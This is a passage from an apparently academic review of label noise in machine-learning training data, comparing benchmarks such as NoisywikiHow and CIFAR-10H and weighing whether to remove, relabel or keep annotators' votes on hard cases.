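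Gu and colleagues found that these errors were more harmful than random flips in tasks with two classes but less harmful on CIFAR-100. They suggest that errors in a two-class task damage the boundary between the classes, whereas with 100 classes the models mostly confuse similar ones, such as two mammals. Their baseline was purely random flips, so we can't tell how much of the CIFAR-100 result is due to individual items and how much to similar classes.

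Wu, Ding and colleagues (2023) created *NoisywikiHow*, a text benchmark in which a model reads one step from a how-to article and chooses the writer's goal from 158 categories. They introduced errors by keeping a label and replacing its step with a very similar one from another category. For example, "Rinse off the paste using warm water", from an article on lightening skin, received the label "Coloring Hair", which many annotators would consider reasonable.

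The benchmark has three sources of error, meant to represent ambiguous items, lack of expertise and attention slips. But Wu and colleagues used text similarity to place all three. The supposed slips differ only in affecting rare categories, so they do not behave like random slips. The benchmark contains no measured human errors, and Wu and colleagues cite Beigman Klebanov and Beigman for evidence that people mislabel hard cases. The benchmark therefore assumes the hard-case view and cannot test it.

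Islam and colleagues instead made images harder to label by blurring, fogging or otherwise degrading them, so they knew why each one had become difficult. Four models then labelled the degraded images. The researchers report that, when about 11% of labels were wrong, their labels were closer to CIFAR-10H than those of Gu and colleagues, with distances of 0.133 and 0.146 against 0.180.

This comparison is weaker than it looks. The distances they give for the older benchmark are identical to those Gu and colleagues published, which were measured from the human votes with added errors. The distances they calculated themselves rise almost in step with the error rate, from 0.133 at 10% to 0.653 at 65%, as they would if measured from the original votes. Only about 5% of those votes are wrong, so perfectly correct labels would have a distance of about 0.05. A small distance may therefore mean only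 that a benchmark has few errors, not that its errors resemble human ones.

They also report that DivideMix fails when about half the labels are wrong. In two settings, they trained it on the original images with the labels that the models had given to degraded copies. It was about 45% accurate on undegraded test images, compared with about 60% for standard training. One reason could be that many wrong labels shared a pattern, which made them easy to learn, so they no longer had high losses. In one setting, the share of images labelled "frog" rose by 22 percentage points. But DivideMix was also 15 points worse than standard training when 11% of labels were wrong, whereas Wei and colleagues found it 10 points better at 17%. The two studies must have used the method differently, so the label errors may not fully explain the low scores.

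Methods that treat a high loss as a sign of a wrong label can fail when the wrong labels are plausible. In Co-Teaching, two networks each choose the examples with the lowest losses for the other to train on. It beat standard training at low and moderate error rates, but its accuracy fell to between 43% and 45% when about half the labels were wrong. Wu and colleagues also found that it usually did worse than standard training on their benchmark, where the losses of correctly and incorrectly labelled examples overlapped.

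### Removing hard cases, relabelling them or keeping the votes

Beigman and Beigman Klebanov recommend removing as many hard cases as possible from training data as well as from tests. A second annotator would disagree with the first on about half of them. In the example with 10,000 items, dropping the items they disagree on would remove 750 of the 1,500 hard cases and reduce the worst-case bias for a 0-1 learner from 0.9% to 0.64%. Spending the same money on single labels for another 10,000 items would also reduce it to 0.64%. For the voted perceptron, more data of the same kind would not help in the worst case, but removing hard cases would.

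The 2014 experiment supports removing hard cases from the training data only if accuracy on easy items matters most, since accuracy on hard words fell slightly. Removal can also discard easy items by mistake. Reidsma and op den Akker train one classifier per annotator, and disagreement between the classifiers could be used to identify hard cases. Beigman and Beigman Klebanov warn that each classifier may have its own hard case bias, in which case the classifiers would also disagree on some easy items close to the boundary, which are the most useful for learning.

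In Zuo and colleagues' 2025 experiment, removing only the labels that annotators had withdrawn made models worse at predicting crowd votes, even though it sounds safer.

Relabelling keeps the item, and makes sense when the item has a right answer that someone can find. Gu and colleagues gave a correction model the right labels for 10% of the data, along with information about who had supplied each noisy label. Training on the corrected labels often worked better than giving an ordinary classifier the same information about the right answers, especially when there were many errors. However, the noisy labels came from models, and human annotators may be harder to characterise. In *NoisywikiHow*, a method that gradually replaces labels with averages of the classifier's own predictions beat ordinary training at every error rate.

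DivideMix's success on CIFAR-10N is the best evidence here for relabelling after human errors. But every photograph in CIFAR-10 has one correct class, and classifiers are scored against it. The sentence "I have never had a meal like it" can be praise or complaint, and the same procedure would keep one reading and discard the other.

If a team keeps the votes, it can train a classifier to predict their proportions instead of a single label. When six of ten people choose "complaint", the usual training loss is lowest if the classifier gives that label a probability of 60%. Nobody has to decide beforehand whether the other four made an error. Peterson and colleagues collected CIFAR-10H's votes partly for this kind of training, and report that it makes image classifiers more robust.

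The classifier will also learn the annotators' mistakes. If people slip on 5% of clear complaints, it will tend to give those reviews a 95% probability of being complaints, which seldom matters. If 70% of readers misunderstand the review with piled-up negatives, it will learn to give the wrong answer a higher probability than the right one, and collecting more votes will only bring its estimate closer to 70%.
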